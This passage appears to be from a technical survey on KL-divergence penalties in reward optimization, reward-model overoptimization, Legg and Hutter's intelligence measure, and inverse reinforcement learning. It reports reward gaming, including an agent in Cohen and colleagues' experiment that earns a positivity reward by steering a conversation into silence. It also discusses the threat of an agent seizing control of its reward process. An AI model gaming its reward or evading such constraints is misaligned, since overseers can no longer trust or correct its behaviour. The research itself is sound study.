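The rest comes from how best-of-16 selects responses. If we picked at random from the top sixteenth of responses, the KL divergence would be ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and the average optimization power would be exactly 1 nat higher. The best of 16 is in the top sixteenth only 64 per cent of the time, so its KL divergence is 0.94 nats lower than if we picked this way, but its average optimization power is only 0.39 nats lower.

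KL divergence also does not depend on which responses are better. If we kept the worst of the 16 responses, the divergence would still be 1.84 nats, but the average optimization power would fall to 1/16 of a nat.

The assumption about ties matters too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had often treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If the reference has two possible answers to a question, each with probability one half, the best of 16 is almost always the better one. The KL divergence is then about 0.69 nats, and it cannot exceed ln 2 however large n is. Mroueh (2024) proves the bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* by a reduction to exponential variables and gives conditions under which it is exact.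 The continuous case above meets these conditions.

### What Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used KL divergence to study what happens when a policy optimizes an imperfect reward too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized GPT-3 series language models against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

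With d = √KL and the starting gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. By these formulas, best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence at its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its own peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

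KL divergence was a useful scale within any one method but not for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* makes the same point: "not all nats are equal." When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores rather than at equal KL divergence, the results looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

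A policy can move a long way from the reference without affecting the reward. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a greeting that the reference used 1 per cent of the time. If nothing else changes, this adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence, even if the reward model gives the same score with or without the greeting. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL divergence to separate such changes from those that can affect the reward. If we group responses into classes with equal reward, the total divergence is the divergence between the class probabilities plus the average divergence within classes. Only changes in the class probabilities can affect the reward. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little to the KL divergence.

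Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. In their setting, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the reference policy. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

Mroueh explains why the square root of KL appears in these curves. If rewards under the reference have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy, however it is trained, can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL), with KL in nats. For the best of 16 samples this limit is 1.92σ, and with normally distributed rewards the actual gain is 1.77σ. The reference therefore limits how much the average reward can rise for a given KL, and this limit is low when the reference's answers all have nearly the same reward.

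### When the reference only imitates people

Developers also use the penalty for safety, assuming that the trained policy will rarely do what the reference would almost never do. But the reference is usually only a model of people's behaviour, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can make the penalty unreliable.

Suppose that trusted people never take some action, but an imitator trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 1 per cent because the training data were too limited to rule it out. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, although its divergence from the people is infinite. Training the imitator keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ people).

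The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how cheap such actions can be for an ideal imitator. The imitator is a Bayesian mixture of all computable ways of behaving, weighted by the universal prior, and it has observed a period of trusted human actions. The agent has a computable utility function U and predicts its environment with the same kind of mixture. An event E now happens for the first time. Then, for any value v below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve, some policy achieves more than v while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life and whatever it observes, is less than

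K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

Here ξ is the probability that the mixture gives to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The term K(v·ξ) accounts for the information the search needs about its target value. Choosing a slightly lower v can often reduce this term.

To prove this, take any program in the mixture that predicts people's behaviour, and add an instruction: once E has happened, search for a policy that scores well on U and follow it. This lengthens the program by the number of bits in the bound. Both programs make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't change the odds between them. If the extra instruction takes 100 bits, the altered programs together keep at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total weight. A policy that follows the instruction is therefore at most 100 bits from the imitator. This limit applies to the whole sequence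 of actions, so over a million actions the average is at most 0.0001 bits per action.

The agent can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs, using none of its KL budget in the meantime. More training data makes the simplest unprecedented event more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One simple unprecedented event is the arrival of a time step with a short description, such as step 10¹⁰⁰.

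The bound depends on the choice of universal machine, as any bound built from program lengths does. On a machine where search programs are very long, d is large and the theorem guarantees little. Cohen and colleagues take d to be small, since it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The step from high utility to danger also requires their assumption that the agent can get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the process that rewards it.

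### An experiment with a silent teacher

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive they were, and the agent received these scores as reward. Mixtral's base model also served as the reference policy. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes.

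With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, the base model assigned high probability to continued silence. The agent used most of its budget to start the silence and very little to maintain it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it went silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time.

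When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total KL budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should think about total KL divergence, not the average per token.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern and then continue that pattern while adding little to its distance from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple whatever the reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether plans that maximize reward are usually simple.

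The proposed remedy is to replace the reference policy with a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the leading hypotheses, a policy's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second.

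The prior affects this remedy too. A threshold α sets the minimum posterior weight a hypothesis needs to count as leading. The guarantee that the true demonstrator stays in the leading set with probability at least 1 − δ requires α to be less than δ times the demonstrator's prior weight. If the shortest program for the demonstrator has 1,000 bits, that weight could be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A threshold that low admits a huge number of hypotheses, and the more they disagree, the more often the imitator has to request help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

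### Other references and other distances

Most recent methods keep KL divergence but differ in their choice of reference. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), which is about learning from an expert's behaviour, the reference can be a policy trained to copy the expert or one that gives every action equal probability, in which case the penalty just rewards randomness.

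*Potential emergence in LLM agents* instead updates the reference after each round of training, which weakens the penalty. If each round reaches its optimum with the same reward and β, ten rounds have the same result as one round with a tenth of the penalty. In the earlier example, two rounds at β = 0.2 are enough to make B more likely than A. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) shrinks the penalty to zero during training, so the reference stabilizes early training but doesn't directly constrain the final policy.

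*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy should move from the reference, given the number of human comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. In the paper's mathematical model, the best possible gain grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow like log M, so 500 times as much data justifies only about 6 more nats.

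They tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data for that proxy hardly distinguish the two formulas, though they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the comparisons contained no errors.

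Researchers have also tried replacing KL divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) extends the penalty to the broad family of f-divergences, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses χ² divergence, a member of this family, to compare how often two policies visit each combination of state and action. The same optimization can look very different depending on which measure is used. By Mroueh's formulas, going from the best of 16 samples to the best of 60,000 raises KL divergence from 1.84 to 10 nats in the continuous case. The same change raises χ² divergence from about 7 to about 30,000, but total variation distance, which can't exceed 1, rises only from 0.78 to 0.9998.

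Total variation is a poor choice for safety. Cohen and colleagues prove that when total variation from the reference policy is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the agent's reward, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

A sufficiently pessimistic reward model may also make any penalty unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but policies trained on a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic did better without one.

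## Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure and the choice of universal machine

Optimization power and KL divergence apply to one task at a time. A measure of general intelligence has to combine an agent's results in many environments, so whoever defines it has to decide how much each environment counts. Weighting them all equally can give every agent the same score.

### Equal weights and no free lunch

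Suppose each box in a row contains a 0 or a 1, and a search program has to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. If every way of filling the boxes is equally likely, opening some of them gives no information about the others, and each unopened box contains a 1 with probability one half. Every order of search therefore does equally well on average.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. If all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values are equally likely, then all search methods that never try the same point twice do equally well on average. For example, a method that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that descends towards lower values. Igel and Toussaint later showed that all methods are equal if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different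 order have the same probability. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) starts from this condition.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for agents that interact with an environment. Each environment is a finite-state machine, and all machines of the same size have equal weight. If no machine ever returns to an earlier state, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best learning program and an agent that chooses actions by coin flip both score 0.5. For every machine that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, another machine is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent can't tell the two apart before it acts, and it never returns to the same state to use what it has learned.

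Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the ban on repeated states, because some irreversible process is always under way. People can still learn because similar situations tend to have similar results. Weighting all environments equally removes that tendency, so a useful measure has to give more weight to environments whose past helps predict their future.

### How much a preference for simplicity helps

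The universal prior favours such environments. If only the first box in a row contains a 1, a short program can describe the row, however many boxes there are. If the 1 is in an arbitrary box among a million, the program usually needs about 20 bits to specify which one. The two rows contain the same values in a different order but have different probabilities, so the condition for no free lunch fails. Everitt and colleagues prove that some search methods then find the maximum sooner than others, provided the search space exceeds a size that depends on the universal machine.

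They also prove that the advantage is limited, because search time still grows in proportion to the number of boxes, as it does for random search. When exactly one of a million boxes contains a 1 and every position is equally likely, any method opens about 500,000 boxes on average. Rows with a single 1 together keep at least a fixed share of the universal prior as the number of boxes grows, because the larger number of positions makes up for the smaller weight of each. If 1 per cent of the prior is spread evenly over these rows, even the best method opens an average of at least 5,000 of a million boxes, or 50,000 of ten million.

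The share may be far smaller than 1 per cent, so methods may still differ greatly in practice. Another argument by Everitt and colleagues uses the fact that a program can work out the function on which any given computable search method does worst. That function is therefore not much more complex than the method. For a method with a 100-bit description, this argument guarantees only that the search covers, on average, a fraction of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space. The underlying problem, as they point out, is that many functions are simple to describe but hard to optimize.

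### The 2007 measure and AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the universal prior to define intelligence itself. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions and summed them up as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned this into a formula. The intelligence of an agent with policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

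V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Rewards are never negative and total at most 1 in any environment. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

Legg and Hutter justify this choice by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is the best. If an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. Weighting environments by simplicity usually rewards agents that predict the simple continuation.

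The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An extremely complex environment can give the full reward whatever the agent does. Hibbard objects that programs usually serve as answers when people apply Occam's razor, whereas in this measure they serve as questions. Longer programs can be harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. But because there are infinitely many environments and the weights have a finite sum, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

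Narrow expertise therefore adds very little to an agent's score. If the rules of chess and a standard opponent take 1,000 bits to describe, perfect chess adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter conclude that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a very simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward for each action after each observation and usually picks the action with the highest average.

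AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by giving each computable environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)) and updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and reward. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing actions the same way. No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable.

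AIXI gets the highest Υ score largely by construction, because it maximizes expected reward under the prior, and Υ is that expected reward. Both are the sum of the agent's rewards in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight. But this holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same universal machine.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the universal machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose one agent earns the full reward in environment A and nothing elsewhere, and another earns the full reward in environment B and nothing elsewhere. On one machine, A takes 10 bits to describe and B takes 12, so the first agent scores four times as high. On another machine, A takes 13 bits and B takes 10, so the second agent scores eight times as high. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent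 agents. They also reported that the ranking of the simple agents they discussed was not very sensitive to which natural machine was chosen.

### Putting most of the weight on one environment

Hibbard showed a year later how much the choice of machine can distort the measure. Suppose the one-bit program "1" produces a game of chess, and every other environment needs a program that begins with at least 11 zeros. The machine is still universal, but chess has a weight of 0.5 and all other environments together have less than 0.001. A perfect chess program scores at least 0.5, while an agent that can learn almost any other environment but loses at chess scores less than 0.001.

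Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, made this kind of construction systematic. Their version of the measure discounts future rewards and scales each agent's result in each environment to lie between 0 and 1. They start from the lemma that multiplying all the weights of a universal prior by a positive fraction, then giving some or all of the remaining weight to any one environment, produces another universal prior. This holds because every computable environment still has positive weight.

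For example, suppose the chosen environment offers two actions at the start, left and right. Left leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, and right leads to hell, where it is 0 forever. The new prior is a mixture that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and the ordinary prior a weight of 0.001.

An agent that starts with left gets 0.999 from the chosen environment and a little more from the rest. An agent that starts with right gets nothing from the chosen environment and less than 0.001 from the rest. Only an agent that randomizes its first action can score in between, and later actions make little difference.

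AIXI with the ordinary prior must first go left or right. If it goes right, it scores below 0.001 on the new measure, while a program that always goes left scores above 0.999. If it goes left, we can swap heaven and hell and get the same result with a program that always goes right. So for any given AIXI, some universal prior puts it near the bottom of the scale and a trivial program near the top.

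The invariance theorem does not prevent this. If changing the machine adds at most 10 bits to program lengths, it can divide a score by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But all scores lie between 0 and 1, so a drop that large could take an agent's score from nearly 1 to less than 0.001.

### A prior that makes every action equal

The prior in the heaven-or-hell example rewards one arbitrary choice, but a prior can also make all choices equally good. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior does this for an agent that cares only about a fixed number m of steps. When the agent has two possible actions, their machine first reads m random bits. At each step, one of these bits determines whether the machine swaps the two actions before passing the result to an ordinary machine.

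At every step, the environment is therefore equally likely to receive left or right, whichever the agent presses and whatever it has seen so far. All policies have the same expected reward for the first m steps, and the agent doesn't care about later ones, so every policy, including doing nothing, has the highest possible intelligence. The effect is the same as under equal weights, although the prior is universal.

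The construction depends on m. On this machine no program is shorter than m bits, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime gets longer while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter call such a machine unnatural.

### The dogmatic prior

Their most important construction also works for an unlimited future. It starts with any computable policy, however foolish, and defines an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior predicts for as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with the ordinary prior, weighted, say, 1,000 to 1.

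For example, an AIXI with this dogmatic prior might control a cleaning robot whose chosen policy is to stay in the kitchen. The robot earns an average reward of 0.01 there and would earn 1 in the hallway. As long as it stays in the kitchen, both parts of the prior predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so the odds remain at 1,000 to 1.

Leaving the kitchen gives AIXI at best a reward of 1 with probability 1/1,001, which is worth slightly less than 0.001. Staying is worth 0.01 under both parts of the prior, so AIXI stays. It would consider leaving only if staying were worth less than about 0.001. If the ratio were a million to one instead of a thousand to one, this threshold would be about 0.000001.

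As a corollary, some AIXIs score close to the minimum on an ordinary version of the measure. An agent that tries to get as little reward as possible has the minimum score. That agent isn't computable, but a table of its first moves is, and with discounting only the first moves matter much. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this table will follow it closely enough to score almost as badly. The prior can always be made dogmatic enough, since even a terrible policy retains some chance of reward. This chance remains because environments that will give high reward from then on, whatever the agent does, never lose all their weight.

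Conversely, if the measure itself uses a dogmatic prior, the chosen policy can score as close to the maximum as we like, because AIXI with the same prior has the maximum score and behaves almost exactly like that policy. Leike and Hutter give the example that "do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy. They also prove that, when an agent has a finite lifetime, for any policy some universal prior makes it the only optimal one.

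These results don't show that AIXI performs badly on ordinary machines. They show that no theorem about its performance can hold for every universal machine unless the theorem is very weak. Legg and Hutter had cited proofs that AIXI converges to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can, including in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can go on playing any slot machine that pays something. (Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence reportedly changes only by a constant.)

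AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal machine is chosen, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy would take a different action after some history, there is an environment that produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever for the original policy's action and reward 0 forever for any other.

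### What a rigged prior costs in bits

A natural defence is to allow only universal machines that are close to an ordinary reference machine. Closeness can mean that the reference machine needs only a short interpreter to run the rigged one, or the other way round. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the extra bits in each direction. Here U is the reference machine, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program on U that makes U imitate itself.

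| Prior | Running the rigged machine on U | Running U on the rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, for m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, for policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The threshold ε is the expected reward below which AIXI may abandon the policy. With ε = 0.001, as in the kitchen example, −log₂ ε is 9.97, so running the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes only 10 extra bits. The number of extra bits is the same whether the policy is "stay in the kitchen" or a million-line program. Kolmogorov guessed that even reasonable machines differ by hundreds of bits. If we allowed 200 bits, the threshold could be as low as 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

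Running the rigged machine on the ordinary one requires a description of the chosen policy, so the interpreter's length depends on K(π). Limiting that length excludes dogmatic priors for complicated policies but offers little protection against those for simple policies. "Do nothing" and "always go left" take only a few bits to describe, so a dogmatic prior for either can have short interpreters in both directions.

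The indifference prior is easier to exclude. For a lifetime of a million steps, running the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes a million extra bits. Running the rigged machine on the ordinary one takes only about 20 bits to specify m, plus some overhead, so a limit in that direction alone might not exclude the prior.

### Why prediction recovers and action may not

An equally bad prior does much less harm to a forecaster, because the data arrive whatever the forecaster predicts. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that a sequence of bits is 1,000 times as likely to be random as to be all ones, when in fact it is all ones. Each new bit doubles the odds in favour of "all ones", so after 10 bits the forecaster thinks the two theories are about equally likely, and after 20 it is nearly certain of the right one.

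The robot starts with the same odds of 1,000 to 1 and never corrects them, because it would have to leave the kitchen to get evidence. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. But it doesn't necessarily learn what would happen if it acted differently, which it needs to know to choose well.

The difference appears even when the agent's task is prediction. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is then 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random. If the environment also reveals the correct bit after each guess, AIXI can learn to predict the whole sequence and still keep guessing wrong, because it expects zero reward forever if it departs from the policy.

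Work on prediction therefore still relies on invariance. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the standard practice in algorithmic information theory as proving only theorems that are true for every universal machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) describes one response to the worry about choosing a machine, which is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate.

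A poor choice of machine can still greatly weaken a predictor's error guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained with one machine and tested with another. The guarantee on the predictor's average error keeps the same form, but its constants can grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter between the two machines.

In prediction, the choice of machine can even be learned. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts a prior over universal machines and updates it on a collection of sequences instead of a single one. The total excess error, compared with a predictor that knows the true source of the data, is at most the complexity of that source under the prior over machines. Because this bound is fixed, the average excess error per sequence shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. If the bound is 200 bits, for example, the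 average over 10,000 sequences is at most 0.02 bits per sequence. The prior over machines is still a choice, but it matters less for prediction as more sequences are added.

More data of the same kind doesn't help an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why AIXI may never come to act optimally.

### Adding exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try actions it expects to be bad. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. In the weak version, the shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI achieves this for all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior does. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically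 Optimal Agents*, then built an agent that resembles AIXI but explores more and is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

Occasional random actions do not always provide enough exploration. Suppose an agent takes a random action at step t with probability 1/t, and some feature of the environment is visible only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps stays below 2 however long the agent runs. More reliable methods explore in long bursts. The BayesExp agent does so whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

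Either method would eventually get the robot out of the kitchen. If leaving would settle whether the hallway is hell, the expected information gain is about 0.011 bits, so BayesExp leaves once its threshold falls below that. But when it leaves, it still assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to never receiving any reward again. Leike and Hutter consider this much exploration excessive, since BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

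The robot's belief is false, but some beliefs of this kind are true. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for each "yes" and nothing for each "no". Any intelligent player is saying "yes" every time by the 13th note, but the questioner will shoot a player who says "yes" to that one. A player with a dogmatic prior against saying "yes" to the 13th note would survive, although nothing in the first twelve rounds distinguishes this prior from an absurd superstition.

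*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, because any trap might contain hidden treasure. The definition of asymptotic optimality does not count the loss from entering a trap, because once the agent is in one where all actions are equally bad, any action is optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Then, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. Inaccessible means roughly that, after some time, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring the event about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either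 destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from every state to every other state, so it can recover from any mistake. If an agent's prior covers only Markov decision processes of this kind, and it looks further ahead as time passes, its behaviour becomes optimal without added exploration. The choice of prior then eventually stops mattering, but it still matters in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

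Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, which it does more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with permanent traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But a guarantee of doing at least as well as the mentor is much weaker than optimality, and it depends on the mentor. Mentee may never discover parts of the environment that the mentor doesn't explore.

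### A computable version from 2011

The main early evidence on how much the choice of machine matters in ordinary cases comes from *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), which introduced a practical test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates random programs, runs an agent in the environment each one describes, and averages the rewards. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the average needs no explicit weights.

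The test uses BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as its reference machine, with an added instruction that produces random numbers. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. The test discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 computation steps in one cycle. It needs some limit because it has no way to determine which programs would never halt.

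The first bit of each program determines whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed. Every environment is therefore as likely as its mirror image, and an agent that acts at random scores zero. This is itself a choice of prior. It would cancel the advantage in the heaven-or-hell example, since an agent whose first action is left gains in one version what it loses in the other. A machine could still give most of its weight to a single game and its mirror image, and an agent could then score well by being good at that game alone, if early rewards showed it which version it was playing.

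Legg and Veness tested small learning programs of the time, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 steps per environment, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which picks actions at random.
2. Freq, which mostly picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action.
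4. Q(λ), which spreads each reward over earlier actions as well.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

This is the order Legg and Veness had expected. With fewer steps, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learned slowly. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score. Letting its model use a longer history seemed to stop helping at a depth of about 8, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

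The order was much the same when Legg and Veness used 2, 10 or 20 different symbols on the machine's tape instead of 5, or swapped the positions of rewards and observations. They were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they had tried. But all these variants use almost the same language, so they give little evidence about machines that favour different kinds of environments. Legg and Veness suggested that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. They called the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

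*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. It defines AIXI's optimality as the highest expected reward under the universal prior, and accepts that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, it suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it.

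This could help the robot, but only if the training replaces its prior before it starts to act. If the robot kept its dogmatic prior and watched other robots leave the kitchen unharmed, it would learn nothing about what would happen if it left, because the environment it expects punishes only its own departures and otherwise matches the real one.

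## Inferring a reward function when the agent is assumed rational

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent on rewards that the environment supplies. An observer often has the opposite problem: the behaviour is in plain view and the reward function is unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to work back from the behaviour to the reward. Its standard methods assume that the agent is rational, either perfectly or with mistakes that follow a known formula. (If the agent's rationality is unknown as well, the problem gets harder.)

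Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) its standard form in 2000. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they considered a reward function more useful than a copy of the policy because it carries over better to new situations. The choice of prior also matters most in new situations.

### Two goals in one corridor

A straight corridor has five squares, with a door on square 5. On each turn an agent can step one square to the right or wait, except at the door, where it can only wait. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are two possible reward functions:

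- Door reward: 1 for reaching the right-hand door, and 1 for each further turn spent there.
- Step reward: 1 for each step right.

Because delay lowers the total reward, a rational agent steps right on every turn until it reaches the door, whichever of the two rewards it has. Suppose an observer initially thinks the door reward is four times as likely as the step reward. Since the agent behaves the same way under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 even after a million walks. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a general result which implies that no other method could separate the two rewards from this data either.

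The 4 to 1 odds might come from a preference for short programs, if the door reward takes two fewer bits to write down than the step reward. In a language where the step reward is one bit shorter, the odds are 1 to 2. Two observers who use these different languages will disagree about the odds no matter how long they watch the agent.

If the corridor is bent into a ring, so that a step right from the door leads back to square 1, an agent with the door reward stops at the door and an agent with the step reward circles forever. The observers' priors now give different predictions. Observing once what the agent does at the door would show which reward it has, since a step past the door has probability zero under the door reward.

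### Ng and Russell's inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start by describing every reward function that makes an observed policy π optimal. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. Let P_π be the table of next-state probabilities under π, and P_a the same table when the agent takes action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

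(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value V(s) of each state, which is the total discounted reward from that state under π. So the condition is that no single departure from π leads, on average, to a more valuable next state.

In the corridor, this means V must never fall from one square to the next. That requires R(4) ≤ R(5), R(3) ≤ 0.1R(4) + 0.9R(5), and two similar inequalities for squares 1 and 2. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 satisfy all of them, and so do 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. So does a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

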